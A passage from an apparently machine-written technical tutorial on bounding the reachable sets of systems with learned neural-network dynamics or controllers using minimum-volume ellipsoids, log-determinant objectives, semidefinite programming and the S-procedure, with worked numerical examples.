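# Minimum-volume ellipsoids as bounds on the reachable sets of learned dynamics

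## Reachable sets, learned dynamics and ellipsoids

The reachable set of a dynamical system is the set of all states it can reach at a given step from a given set of initial states. Engineers compute reachable sets to prove that a vehicle, a robot or an industrial process stays within its limits from every permitted start, whereas a simulation covers one start at a time. When part of the system is a neural network, the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so engineers often use an ellipsoid that contains it instead. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation with constraints on whole matrices, can find such an ellipsoid and keep its volume small.

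### The exact set and a larger one

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a position and a velocity. An update map f gives the state one step later, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). Apply f to every point of a set X, and the results form the one-step image of X:

f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}

The reachable sets follow by repetition from the initial set X₀:

R₀ = X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ)

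Take a water tank whose level x, in metres, changes from one minute to the next by the rule

f(x) = 0.8·max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, x − 1)

The tank loses a fifth of its water every minute, and an overflow pipe at one metre drains an additional amount equal to half the water above it. Suppose the level starts anywhere between 0 and 2 metres. Since f increases with x and f(2) = 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, the reachable set after one minute, R₁, is exactly the interval from 0 to 1.1 metres. After two minutes, R₂ is exactly the interval from 0 to 0.83 metres.

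Bounding a reachable set is harder than the one-dimensional case suggests. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, note that even checking whether the image of an ellipsoid under a network fits inside a given safe set is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Even without a network, a complete description of the reachable set of a linear system with bounded inputs takes infinitely many parameters, as Ovseevich and Chernousko (2008) point out in *Methods of Ellipsoidal Estimation for Linear Control Systems*.

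So people use an over-approximation, a set R̄ₜ that certainly contains Rₜ and is usually larger. Interval arithmetic gives a crude one for the tank. The first max in the formula lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the next level lies between −0.5 and 1.6. This interval is correct but wider than necessary, because a next level of 1.6 would require the current level to be 2 metres in one term and at most 1 metre in the other.

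If the operator wants the level to be at most 1.7 metres after a minute, the crude interval R̄₁ proves that it will be, because whatever holds at every point of R̄₁ also holds at every point of the real reachable set inside it. If the limit is 1.2 metres instead, the check fails although the tank is still safe. The levels in R̄₁ that break the limit, from 1.2 to 1.6 metres, are ones the tank cannot reach. The failed check alone is not enough to determine whether the water really does rise too high. Showing that a system is unsafe requires an actual trajectory that breaks the limit, and simulation is a good way to look for one.

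Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, describe the same asymmetry for a network on its own. The check never passes an unsafe network, but it rejects some safe ones, and how many depends on how tight the enclosure is. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, want tight bounds because a loose bound can fail to verify a system that meets its specification.

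An analyst can also compute enclosures one step at a time, without knowing the exact sets. If R̄ₜ contains Rₜ, and R̄ₜ₊₁ contains f(R̄ₜ), then R̄ₜ₊₁ contains Rₜ₊₁. However, the slack in each enclosure carries over to the next.

### Two things called learned dynamics

"Learned dynamics" covers any update map with a component fitted to data. In practice the phrase has two quite different uses, and a reader who confuses them will misunderstand what a proof is about.

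Most of the networks in question are ReLU networks, named after the rectified linear unit, the function max(0, ·). Three lines define one with m hidden layers:

z₀ = x

zₖ₊₁ = max(0, Wₖzₖ + bₖ), for k = 0, …, m − 1

f(x) = Wₘzₘ + bₘ

The matrices Wₖ and vectors bₖ are the weights and biases learned in training, and the max acts on each entry separately. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, which is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to its input). If we fix which neurons are on, the network is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The difficulty is that there can be many on-off patterns. Thirty neurons allow up to 2³⁰, about a billion, though a given set of inputs may produce only a few.

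The tank formula is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two neurons. Its weights are W₀ = (1; 1) and W₁ = (0.8 −0.5), where semicolons separate rows, and its biases are b₀ = (0; −1) and b₁ = 0. If an engineer fitted these numbers to past readings, the network would be a learned model that takes the present state and outputs the next one. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a model of this kind. The method starts from a single measured state, carries a nominal prediction forward through the learned model, and grows an ellipsoid around the prediction to cover the accumulated error.

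The other use of the phrase keeps the physics known and puts the network in the controller. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, take as one of their examples the double integrator, a point mass with position p and velocity v that receives a push u once a second:

xₜ₊₁ = F xₜ + G uₜ, with x = (p; v), F = (1 1; 0 1) and G = (0.5; 1)

F and G come from Newton's laws, and only the rule that picks u is learned. A toy version with one neuron would be u = −max(0, 0.5p + v). If the mass is at rest at position 2, this rule gives u = −1, and one second later the mass is at position 1.5 with velocity −1. A system that computes its control input from its own state is called a closed loop. Substituting the network π(x) for u in the physics gives a single update map, f(x) = Fx + Gπ(x).

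The two cases differ in where modelling error can enter. In the tank, the network approximates the water's dynamics, so a proof about the network applies to the tank only with a bound on the difference between them. In the double integrator, the network is the controller that runs on board, so the analysis has it exactly, and any modelling error is in F, G and the disturbances that the equation omits. Everett and colleagues, for instance, add bounded process and measurement noise to a linear system of this form. A system can also have both learned dynamics and a learned controller. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers this combination, though it encloses the states with polynomials and intervals instead of ellipsoids.

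### Two ways to write an ellipsoid

An ellipsoid is a stretched, rotated and shifted ball. The form closest to geometry uses a centre c and a shape matrix P:

{x : (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1}

Here P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Its eigenvectors point along the ellipsoid's axes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the half-lengths of those axes.

Optimisation papers often prefer a form with a scaling matrix A and an offset b:

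{x : ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1}

The ellipsoid {x : ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1} is the set of points that the map x ↦ Ax + b sends into the unit ball. A larger A gives a smaller ellipsoid, since the map sends fewer points into the ball. When A is symmetric, factoring it out gives ‖Ax + b‖² = (x + A⁻¹b)ᵀA²(x + A⁻¹b). Comparing this with the form (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1 gives c = −A⁻¹b and P = A⁻². Conversely, A = P^(−1/2) and b = −Ac.

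Here is the conversion with numbers. Let

c = (3; 1) and P = (2.5 1.5; 1.5 2.5)

The eigenvalues of P are 4, in the direction (1; 1), and 1, in the direction (1; −1). The ellipse therefore has half-axes of length 2 and 1, tilted at 45 degrees. The matrix A keeps the directions and takes the eigenvalues 4 and 1 to the power −1/2, which gives 1/2 and 1:

A = (0.75 −0.25; −0.25 0.75) and b = −Ac = (−2; 0)

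The point (4; 0), which differs from the centre by (1; −1), serves as a check. The scaling form gives Ax + b = (1; −1), whose squared length is 2. The shape form also gives 2, so the point is outside the ellipsoid under both forms. The power −1/2 applies to the matrix as a whole, not to each entry. Raising the entry 2.5 to that power gives about 0.63, which is not an entry of A.

Papers use different names and letters for these matrices. Halder (2018), in *Smallest Ellipsoid Containing p-Sum of Ellipsoids with Application to Reachability Analysis*, uses "shape matrix" for the matrix that appears inverted, P in the notation here. Other papers use the name for A. Hu and colleagues write their computed sets with A and b, but describe the initial set of one example by a centre and a "shape matrix" with first entry 0.05². That entry belongs to a P, for a half-axis of 0.05; the matching entry of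 A would be 20. Halder also writes ellipsoids as xᵀAx + 2xᵀb + c ≤ 0, where A is P⁻¹, the square of the scaling matrix, and c is a number instead of the centre. The quickest way to identify the matrix in an unfamiliar paper is to check how it changes when the ellipsoid doubles in width. P grows fourfold, the scaling matrix halves, and P⁻¹ falls to a quarter.

### Why ellipsoids, and what they cost

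An ellipsoid in n dimensions takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers for the symmetric matrix and n for the centre, or roughly n²/2 in total. A six-state quadrotor therefore needs 27. A box needs only 12, but it cannot tilt, so it loses any link between variables such as position and velocity. A general polytope, a shape with flat faces, can follow the true set as closely as one likes, but someone has to choose the faces. Hu and colleagues report that good choices give very tight bounds in low dimensions but can become prohibitively hard to find in higher ones.

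The other attraction is exactness under affine maps. If x ranges over the ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix P, then Wx + d ranges over precisely the ellipsoid with centre Wc + d and shape matrix WPWᵀ. Push the ellipse above through the double integrator with no control input, and the new centre is (4; 1) and the new shape matrix is (8 4; 4 2.5). Nothing is lost. An upright box under the same map becomes a slanted parallelogram, and a fresh upright box around it adds area that the system never visits. (If W squashes some direction flat, WPWᵀ has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse, and the formulas with P⁻¹ need care.)

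An ellipsoid no longer describes the reachable set exactly when the map is not affine, as with a ReLU network. Adding ellipsoids also loses exactness. The set of all sums of a point from one ellipsoid and a point from another is convex but generally not an ellipsoid, as Halder explains, so even a linear system with an ellipsoid of disturbances needs a new enclosing ellipsoid at each step.

Ovseevich and Chernousko calculate how much ellipses overestimate the reachable set of a simple system with no neural network, a point mass that starts at rest under a push of at most 1. In normalised coordinates the exact reachable set has area 0.667. The ellipse with the smallest final area in the family they study has area 0.859, about 29 per cent too much. Minimising the growth of the area at every instant instead gives a final area of 1.249, or 87 per cent too much. Minimising growth at each instant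 can evidently add more excess area than the ellipsoidal shape itself does.

### Matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix X is positive semidefinite, written X ⪰ 0, if zᵀXz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Equivalently, X has no negative eigenvalue. A 2×2 matrix (a b; b d) is positive semidefinite exactly when a ≥ 0, d ≥ 0 and ad ≥ b².

A linear matrix inequality, or LMI, requires a matrix to be positive semidefinite when its entries depend affinely on some unknowns. A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a convex function of the unknowns (a linear one, in the strict textbook form) subject to such constraints. The one-minute reachable set of the tank gives a small example. Look for the shortest interval that contains the levels 0 and 1.1. An interval is a one-dimensional ellipsoid, {x : (x − c)²/p ≤ 1}, with an unknown centre c and an unknown squared half-width p. It contains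 a level v when

(p v − c; v − c 1) ⪰ 0

because the 2×2 test turns this into p ≥ (v − c)². The condition is quadratic in c, yet every entry of the matrix is affine in p and c, and so this is an LMI. Write it once for v = 0 and once for v = 1.1, and minimise p. The answer is c = 0.55 and p = 0.3025, a half-width of 0.55, which is the interval from 0 to 1.1.

LMIs are useful because the unknowns that satisfy them form a convex set, since the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. A solver therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993) observed in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* that a wide range of control problems can be written with LMIs, and that computers solve these problems very efficiently even though very few have a formula for the answer.

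The tank example is simpler than the general case because it starts from the two extreme levels. A network with many inputs has no such short list of points, so containment has to hold for infinitely many points at once. The difficult part is expressing that condition as a single LMI.

### From bounded noise to neural networks

Ellipsoidal bounds are older than the optimisation methods now used to compute them. In the 1960s control theorists began to study systems whose disturbances are unknown but bounded, without assigning probabilities to them. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credit Hans Witsenhausen with first treating the state estimate as a set of possible states, and Fred Schweppe with the algorithm that encloses this set in an ellipsoid and updates the ellipsoid as measurements arrive. Schweppe's *Recursive state estimation* (1968) covers linear systems with bounds on either the size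 or the total energy of the errors.

Bertsekas and Rhodes showed that under an energy bound the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid, and that the equations for its centre and matrix match those of the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise. With a separate bound at each instant, which they considered the more practical case, the set is not an ellipsoid, so they enclosed it in one. In their companion paper, *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971), they asked when a feedback controller can keep the state inside a given tube against the worst disturbances, and again used ellipsoids to approximate the sets.

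For linear systems, much of this work needed only explicit formulas or differential equations, and general-purpose solvers came later. In their *Convex Optimization* slides, Boyd and Vandenberghe date polynomial-time interior-point methods for nonlinear convex problems from the late 1980s, and the spread of semidefinite programming through engineering from about 1990. The older formulas are still useful. For sums of ellipsoids, Halder's fixed-point iteration runs more than a hundred times faster than the equivalent semidefinite program, with no significant loss of accuracy.

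For neural networks there was no such formula. In two 2019 papers, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas replaced each activation function with quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. They then solved an SDP to find an ellipsoid containing every output these inequalities allow, including all outputs of the original network. Hu and colleagues (2020) placed the network in a closed loop with a linear system and repeated the calculation at each time step, using a double integrator and a quadrotor as examples. They presented this as the first method based on convex optimisation for closed loops of this kind. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) derives new inequalities that fit into the same SDP, which can still use an ellipsoid as the outer set.

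To apply the method to a particular system, an analyst first chooses a measure of size, almost always the logarithm of a determinant, and writes the containment condition as an LMI. A solver returns a candidate ellipsoid, which the analyst needs to check because solvers work in finite precision. The analyst then carries the ellipsoid forward through time, enlarges it if the network is only a model of the real system, and compares the result with the safety limits. If the comparison fails, the analyst looks for the step that lost the most accuracy and considers whether a different set shape or method would lose less.

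## Why the log-determinant measures size

Many ellipsoids contain any given reachable set, so a solver needs a single number to rank them, usually volume. Solvers use the determinant because it is the factor by which a linear map multiplies volume, and they take its logarithm because that makes minimizing the volume a convex problem.

### From volume to a determinant

Since x ↦ Ax + b maps an ellipsoid onto the unit ball, the inverse map u ↦ A⁻¹(u − b) turns the ball back into the ellipsoid. The shift leaves the volume alone, and the matrix A⁻¹ multiplies it by 1/det A, a positive number because A is positive definite. Jones and Peet (2018), in *Using SOS for Optimal Semialgebraic Representation of Sets*, derive this rule from the change-of-variables formula for integrals. Since P = A⁻², the same factor is the square root of det P:

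volume = κₙ / det A = κₙ √(det P), with κₙ = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1)

Here κₙ is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula gives 2 for an interval, π for a disc and 4π/3 for a ball in three dimensions.

A matrix's determinant is the product of its eigenvalues, so the volume is κₙ times the product of the half-axes. Yildirim (2006) uses this eigenvalue form in *On the Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoid of Ellipsoids*. For the tilted ellipse in the example above, with half-axes 2 and 1, det P = 2.5² − 1.5² = 4 and det A = 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.5. Both versions of the formula give an area of 2π.

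Taking logarithms gives

log volume = log κₙ − log det A = log κₙ + ½ log det P

The first term depends only on the dimension. The ellipsoid of smallest volume is therefore the one with the largest log det A.

### Why the logarithm is needed

Maximising det A would give the same ellipsoid, but det A is not concave, and convex solvers can only maximise concave functions. In two dimensions, the matrices I and 3I have determinants 1 and 9. Their midpoint, 2I, has determinant 4, but a concave function would be at least the average, 5, there. Log det A is concave. At 2I it is log 4, about 1.39, which is above the average of log 1 and log 9, about 1.10.

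To prove that log det is concave in general, it is enough to check every straight line through the set of positive definite matrices. Take a positive definite A, a symmetric direction V, and any t for which A + tV is still positive definite. Factor out the square root of A on both sides:

A + tV = A^(1/2) (I + t A^(−1/2) V A^(−1/2)) A^(1/2)

Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of A^(−1/2) V A^(−1/2). The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

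g(t) = log det(A + tV) = log det A + Σ log(1 + tλᵢ)

g′(t) = Σ λᵢ/(1 + tλᵢ)

g″(t) = −Σ λᵢ²/(1 + tλᵢ)²

The second derivative is never positive, so g is concave along every line. It is zero only when every λᵢ is zero, that is, when V = 0, so log det is strictly concave.

YALMIP's *Determinant maximization*, a help page for a MATLAB optimisation toolbox, offers the geometric mean of the eigenvalues, det(·)^(1/n), as an alternative to the log-determinant. Both functions are concave and have the same maximiser.

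### Minimising log det P, and other slips

The proof applies to any positive definite matrix, so log det P is concave in P. But finding the smallest ellipsoid means minimising log det P, and minimising a concave function is not a convex problem. For example, suppose an axis-aligned ellipse has squared half-axes p₁ and p₂ that add up to 4, with p₁ between 1 and 2.5. Then det P = p₁(4 − p₁), which is 3 at p₁ = 1, rises to 4 at p₁ = 2 and falls to 3.75 at p₁ = 2.5. A descent method that starts at p₁ = 2.2 moves to 2.5 and stops there, although the ellipse at p₁ = 1 is smaller.

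Sometimes a minimum-volume problem is non-convex only because of the variables used to describe the ellipsoid. To cover a finite list of points v, one can minimise −log det A subject to ‖Av + b‖ ≤ 1 for each point, which is a convex problem. If the same problem is written in P and c, the constraints become the LMIs of the tank example, which are still convex, but the objective is not. The ellipsoids and their volumes are unchanged, and no new local minima appear, because each P corresponds to exactly one A. However, a convex solver cannot accept the objective in this form. The usual remedy is to take A and b as the unknowns, or P⁻¹, since −log det P⁻¹ is convex in P⁻¹.

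A sign error usually makes the program unbounded. An analyst who maximises log det P, or minimises log det A, rewards large ellipsoids, and a large enough ellipsoid satisfies any containment condition. With b = 0 and A = εI, for instance, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1/ε, and log det A = n log ε falls without limit as ε shrinks. If A instead grows without limit, the ellipsoid is collapsing. The sign is then right, and the likely cause is a missing containment constraint or a set with no thickness in some direction. (A designer who wants the largest invariant set inside a safe region, a set that the closed loop never leaves, does maximise log det P, and that problem has a concave objective.)

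Using the same letter for different matrices causes similar errors. JuMP's *Example*, a tutorial on minimal ellipses for an optimisation package in the Julia language, maximises log det P, but its P is the scaling matrix, A in the notation here. Anyone who copies that objective into a program written with a shape matrix gets an unbounded problem. YALMIP writes its ellipsoid as xᵀPx ≤ 1 and describes the volume as proportional to det P, but in that form the volume is proportional to (det P)^(−1/2). The page's own program minimises −det P, which implies that the volume falls as det P grows. The doubling test for identifying a matrix also works on determinants. Doubling an ellipse's axes cuts the determinant of the scaling matrix to a quarter and that of P⁻¹ to a sixteenth, and increases that of the shape matrix P sixteenfold.

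Converting the objective back into an area is another useful check. The solver in JuMP's example works with the square of the scaling matrix A and returns an objective of −4.04. This is log det A², or twice log det A, so the area is π·e^2.02, about 23.7. Overlooking the factor of two would give an area of about 179.

### Only one smallest ellipsoid

For a bounded set with some thickness in every direction, exactly one ellipsoid has the smallest volume. Boundedness guarantees that some ellipsoid contains the set, and thickness keeps the volume away from zero. Suppose two different ellipsoids, (A₀, b₀) and (A₁, b₁), both contained such a set S and shared the smallest volume. Weber and Schröcker (2009), in *Davis' Convexity Theorem and Extremal Ellipsoids*, build a third one between them, for example by averaging:

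A = ½(A₀ + A₁), b = ½(b₀ + b₁)

By the triangle inequality, every x in S satisfies

‖Ax + b‖ ≤ ½‖A₀x + b₀‖ + ½‖A₁x + b₁‖ ≤ 1

so the new ellipsoid also contains S. If A₀ and A₁ differ, strict concavity makes log det A larger than the value they share, and the new ellipsoid is smaller than the supposed minimum. If A₀ and A₁ are equal, the two ellipsoids are shifted copies of each other and averaging does not change the volume. But then ‖Ax + b‖² is at most 1 − ¼‖b₀ − b₁‖² throughout S, which leaves room to shrink the new ellipsoid. Both cases contradict the assumption.

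Averaging the scaling matrices of two ellipses can give an ellipse with a much smaller area. For example, an ellipse with half-axes 2 and ½ along the coordinate axes has area π, as does its copy turned by 90 degrees. Their scaling matrices average to 1.25·I, which corresponds to a disc of radius 0.8 and area 0.64π. This disc contains the intersection of the two ellipses.

This smallest ellipsoid is named after Charles Loewner, born Karel Löwner, and Fritz John. According to *Uniqueness of Maximal Inscribed Parabolas and Minimal Circumscribing Horocycles* (2025), Loewner is believed to have been the first to prove it unique, but he did not publish the proof. John characterised the largest ellipsoid inside a convex set. The Löwner–John theorem also limits how much larger the enclosing ellipsoid can be than the convex set it encloses.

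The set need not be convex, and the image of a set under a neural network often isn't. An ellipsoid is convex, so it contains a set exactly when it contains the set's convex hull. A practical SDP may use a containment test that is stricter than necessary. It then finds the smallest ellipsoid that passes the test, which may be larger than the Löwner–John ellipsoid.

Flat sets need separate treatment. If every reachable state lies on a line in the plane, ellipses around the set can have areas arbitrarily close to zero, and log det A has no maximum. *Bounded-error constrained state estimation of LTV systems in presence of sporadic measurements* (2022) deals with ellipsoids whose shape matrices have no inverse, and minimises a pseudo-volume instead of the ordinary volume. Yildirim points to a simpler solution, replacing a flat ellipsoid with a thin one of full dimension.

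### Units and coordinates

A vehicle's state might combine a position in metres with a velocity in metres per second. The choice of metres is arbitrary, so switching to kilometres should not change which ellipsoid counts as smallest.

The smallest-volume ellipsoid around a set S does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Let T be any invertible matrix, such as a change of units or a rotation. An ellipsoid E contains S exactly when TE contains TS, and the volume of TE is |det T| times the volume of E. Changing coordinates therefore multiplies every candidate's volume by the same factor, or adds the same constant to its logarithm, so T maps the smallest ellipsoid around S to the smallest one around TS. Statisticians value the same property. *A generalization of Löwner-John's ellipsoid theorem* (2013) explains that they use the centre of the smallest ellipsoid around a group of data points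 to estimate location, and its matrix to estimate scatter.

Affine invariance also helps with reachability. If one step of a system is an invertible affine map, an analyst can find the minimum-volume ellipsoid before the step and map it forward, or find it after the step, and get the same result.

Two common alternatives, the trace of P and the longest half-axis, lack this property. The trace, which is the sum of P's diagonal entries, equals the sum of the squared half-axes. The longest half-axis is the square root of P's largest eigenvalue. We compare all three measures on an ellipse with half-axes 10 along x₁ and 0.05 along x₂, and on a disc of radius 1, where x₁ is a position in metres and x₂ is a velocity in metres per second. The last two columns express x₁ in kilometres and leave x₂ unchanged, which turns the disc into an ellipse with half-axes 0.001 and 1.

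| Measure | Thin ellipse, x₁ in m | Disc, x₁ in m | Thin ellipse, x₁ in km | Disc, x₁ in km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.5π | π | 0.0005π | 0.001π |
| Trace of P | 100.0025 | 2 | 0.0026 | 1.000001 |
| Longest half-axis | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

The thin ellipse has half the disc's area in either unit. By trace or by longest half-axis, the disc is smaller in metres but larger in kilometres, although neither set has physically changed. The trace adds a squared length to a squared speed, so its value depends on how the two are scaled.

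Measures of size other than volume can also give a unique smallest enclosing ellipsoid. Weber and Schröcker prove uniqueness for any measure that increases strictly with every half-axis and is strictly convex as a function of the eigenvalues of A. The trace of P, which is Σ 1/νᵢ² for eigenvalues νᵢ of A, meets both conditions. The length of the longest half-axis fails the first. For example, a thin ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.1 is enclosed by every ellipse with the same long axis and a short half-axis from 0.1 to 1, and all of these are equally small by this measure.

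Strict increase alone does not guarantee a unique smallest ellipse either. Weber and Schröcker give the example of enclosing the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), when an ellipse's size is its longer half-axis plus sixteen times its shorter one. The circle through the corners has size about 24.04, while two ellipses at right angles to each other, with half-axes of about 2.71 and 1.08, tie for smallest at about 19.92.

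Volume also has the advantage of changing smoothly, unlike the longest axis. The slope of log det A in a direction V is the trace of A⁻¹V, so a solver always has a gradient to follow. The longest axis has a kink wherever two axes tie for longest. If P is diagonal with entries 1 + t and 1 − t, its largest eigenvalue is 1 + |t|, which has a kink at t = 0, where the ellipse is a disc. An SDP can avoid the kink by minimising a number ρ subject to ρI − P ⪰ 0. The trace needs no such reformulation because it is linear in P.

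### When a small volume is a bad bound

Suppose the safety limit is |x₁| ≤ 2, with x₁ in metres. The unit disc lies within this limit. The thin ellipse has half the area but extends to x₁ = 10, so it violates the limit. An ellipsoid with an arbitrarily small volume can still have an arbitrarily long axis, so no volume, however small, is enough to prove that a limit holds.

This comparison matters when an analyst must choose between two finished bounds, but it is slightly misleading about how a single program works. If both ellipses contain the reachable set, so does the ellipse with their averaged scaling matrix. Its half-axes are about 1.82 and 0.095, so its area is 0.17π, smaller than that of either original, and it respects the limit. A program that can choose any enclosing ellipse would therefore never settle on the thin one when the disc was also available.

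A milder version of the problem does occur inside a single program. Let the reachable set be the box |x₁| ≤ 1.5, |x₂| ≤ 0.05. Each measure then gives a different ellipse:

| What the program minimises | Half-width in x₁ | Half-width in x₂ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 2.12 | 0.071 | 0.471 |
| Trace of P | 1.52 | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| Longest half-axis | 1.50 | 1.50 | 7.08 |
| Area, with the half-width in x₁ at most 2 | 2.00 | 0.076 | 0.475 |

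The smallest ellipse by area breaks the position limit, although the box stays well inside it. Minimising the trace or the longest axis gives an ellipse that satisfies the limit, but the bounds on x₂ are then about 6 and 30 times too wide, respectively. If the velocity also had a limit, say |x₂| ≤ 0.2, both of these ellipses would break it. Adding the position limit as a constraint (last row) increases the area by less than one per cent, and the resulting ellipse satisfies both limits.

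Such a constraint is easy to write when the ellipsoid's centre is at the origin. Hashemi and Ruths (2021), in *Generalized Outer Bounds on the Finite Geometric Sum of Ellipsoids*, use the fact that the half-width in the direction of a unit vector a is √(aᵀPa). In terms of P⁻¹, the requirement that it be at most r is the LMI

(P⁻¹ a; aᵀ r²) ⪰ 0

which combines with the convex objective −log det P⁻¹. Minimising the half-width in x₁ and nothing else is a poor substitute. For the box, the half-width can come as close to 1.5 as desired, but only if the ellipse becomes infinitely tall.

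Researchers who compute reachable sets disagree about how serious the problem is. Hashemi and Ruths observe that minimising volume can produce highly eccentric ellipsoids, and argue that the minimum-trace ellipsoid tends to represent the set better because the trace penalises long axes. But *A New Kalman Filter Model for Nonlinear Systems Based on Ellipsoidal Bounding* (2018) reports an example in which minimising either the trace or the determinant flattened the ellipsoid and left more uncertainty in one direction. Minimising the trace reduces the risk of a long axis but does not remove it, and how much it helps depends on the units of the state variables.

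The trace also has a computational advantage for linear systems, where each step adds ellipsoids together. For k ellipsoids centred at the origin with shape matrices Q₁, …, Qₖ, a well-known formula gives an enclosing ellipsoid without any solver:

Q = (Σ √tr Qᵢ) (Σ Qᵢ/√tr Qᵢ)

Halder derives a counterpart for two ellipsoids under a more general kind of sum. *Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) advises against the volume criterion because its formula requires inverting a shape matrix, while the trace formula does not. However, the trace formula is optimal only within a standard family of enclosing ellipsoids, and Hashemi and Ruths show that adding a matrix term can reduce the trace further.

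Volume is the best default when the state mixes units and nobody has set the limits yet, or when the ellipsoid will pass through many more steps. The longest axis is suitable for checking distance in any direction, such as whether a robot stays within a given radius of its planned position, if all the coordinates are lengths.

The trace is a meaningful measure of size when the coordinates have meaningful units, which the safety limits can provide. Dividing each coordinate by its limit makes every limit 1. The diagonal entries of P are the squared half-widths of the ellipsoid along the coordinate axes. If the ellipsoid is centred at the origin and the trace of P is at most 1, each entry is at most 1 and every limit holds. With limits of 2 and 0.2, the minimum-trace ellipse around the scaled box has a trace of exactly 1. In the original units, its half-widths are 1.73 and 0.10, within both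 limits.

### Polynomial sets and matrix ellipsoids

For shapes other than ellipsoids, the log-determinant may not measure volume exactly. An ellipsoid centred at the origin is the set where xᵀMx ≤ 1, with M = P⁻¹. Jones and Peet allow more complicated shapes by replacing x with a vector z(x) of monomials, such as x₁, x₂, x₁² and x₁x₂, which gives the set where z(x)ᵀMz(x) ≤ 1. This set can bend around a curved or non-convex target. They keep the objective −log det M and call the approach "admittedly heuristic".

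They give two reasons to expect it to work. Raising the eigenvalues of M raises the polynomial everywhere, so fewer points stay below 1. In the larger space whose coordinates are the monomials, −log det M measures the volume of an ellipsoid exactly. However, the points that come from an actual x form only a curved surface in that space. The set of interest corresponds to the part of the surface inside the ellipsoid, and a smaller ellipsoid need not contain a smaller part of the surface.

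For a counterexample in one variable, take the monomials x and x² with a diagonal M. The condition 1.96x² + 0.08x⁴ ≤ 1 holds for |x| up to about 0.71, and its determinant is 0.157. The condition 0.5x² + 0.5x⁴ ≤ 1 holds for |x| up to 1, and its determinant is 0.25. The second set is longer, but the objective ranks it as smaller because its −log det M is lower. The containment constraints are still valid, so a poor ranking makes the bound looser but not wrong. Jones and Peet used the method to enclose unions of discs and the long-run behaviour of the Van der Pol oscillator and the Lorenz system. In their experience, higher degrees improved the fit of the unions until numerical errors dominated.

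Matrix ellipsoids have the opposite problem, because the log-determinant still measures volume but the minimisation is no longer convex. They arise when an engineer has only noisy measurements of a linear system and needs to bound a whole matrix of noise values at once. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2026), in *Scalable Outer Approximation of Minkowski Sums of Matrix Ellipsoids for Data-Driven Control*, define one as the set of q × r matrices X with

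(X − C)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (X − C) ⪯ R

where the difference between the right side and the left must be positive semidefinite. Up to a constant, twice the log volume is

q log det R + r log det Q

To enclose a sum of K such sets, Kaminaga and Sasahara use a family of bounds with one positive weight αₖ for each set. The matrix Q is a sum of known matrices divided by the weights, and R is a sum of known matrices multiplied by them. log det Q is convex in the weights, just as −log α is convex in α, but log det R is concave, so the total is generally neither convex nor concave. For ordinary vectors (r = 1), R is a single number that we can set to 1, which removes the concave term, but the term remains when r ≥ 2.

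At each round, their algorithm replaces the objective with a simpler function that lies above it and touches it at the current weights. This function is a sum of separate terms sₖαₖ + tₖ/αₖ, each with its minimum at αₖ = √(tₖ/sₖ), so a round needs no solver. The volume never increases between rounds, and the weights approach points where the slope is zero, though these may not give the smallest volume. The trace criterion has an exact formula even for matrices. In tests with r = 1, where the problem is convex, the algorithm reached the same objective values as a general nonlinear solver and an SDP solver. It also took almost no extra time as the number of ellipsoids rose from 100 to 500 in 50 dimensions, a size at which the SDP solver struggled.

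## Writing containment as a matrix inequality

An ellipsoid {y : ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1} contains the image f(X) when

‖Af(x) + b‖² ≤ 1 for every x in X

Because f contains a neural network, the left side is not quadratic in x. To turn these infinitely many inequalities into a single LMI, Fazlyab and colleagues treat the outputs of the hidden neurons as extra variables. They describe both X and the neurons with quadratic inequalities in all the variables, then look for a weighted sum of those inequalities that proves the containment.

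### The S-procedure

Suppose we know that q₁(ξ) ≥ 0, …, qₖ(ξ) ≥ 0 for some vector ξ, and we want to prove that q₀(ξ) ≤ 0, where every q is a quadratic function. The S-procedure looks for multipliers λ₁, …, λₖ ≥ 0 such that

q₀(ξ) + λ₁q₁(ξ) + … + λₖqₖ(ξ) ≤ 0 for every ξ

If it finds them, q₀(ξ) must be at most zero wherever the known inequalities hold, because the added terms are non-negative there. When we know an equation qᵢ(ξ) = 0 instead of an inequality, its multiplier may have either sign.

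The combined inequality must hold for every ξ, which makes it easy to test. Any quadratic function of ξ can be written as (ξ; 1)ᵀM(ξ; 1) for some symmetric matrix M, and it is at most zero everywhere exactly when M ⪯ 0, meaning that −M is positive semidefinite. The combined matrix M₀ + λ₁M₁ + … + λₖMₖ is affine in the multipliers λ₁, …, λₖ, so a solver can search for them.

As a small example, take the claim that x ≤ 1 whenever 1 − x² ≥ 0. The multiplier ½ proves it, because

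(x − 1) + ½(1 − x²) = −½(x − 1)²

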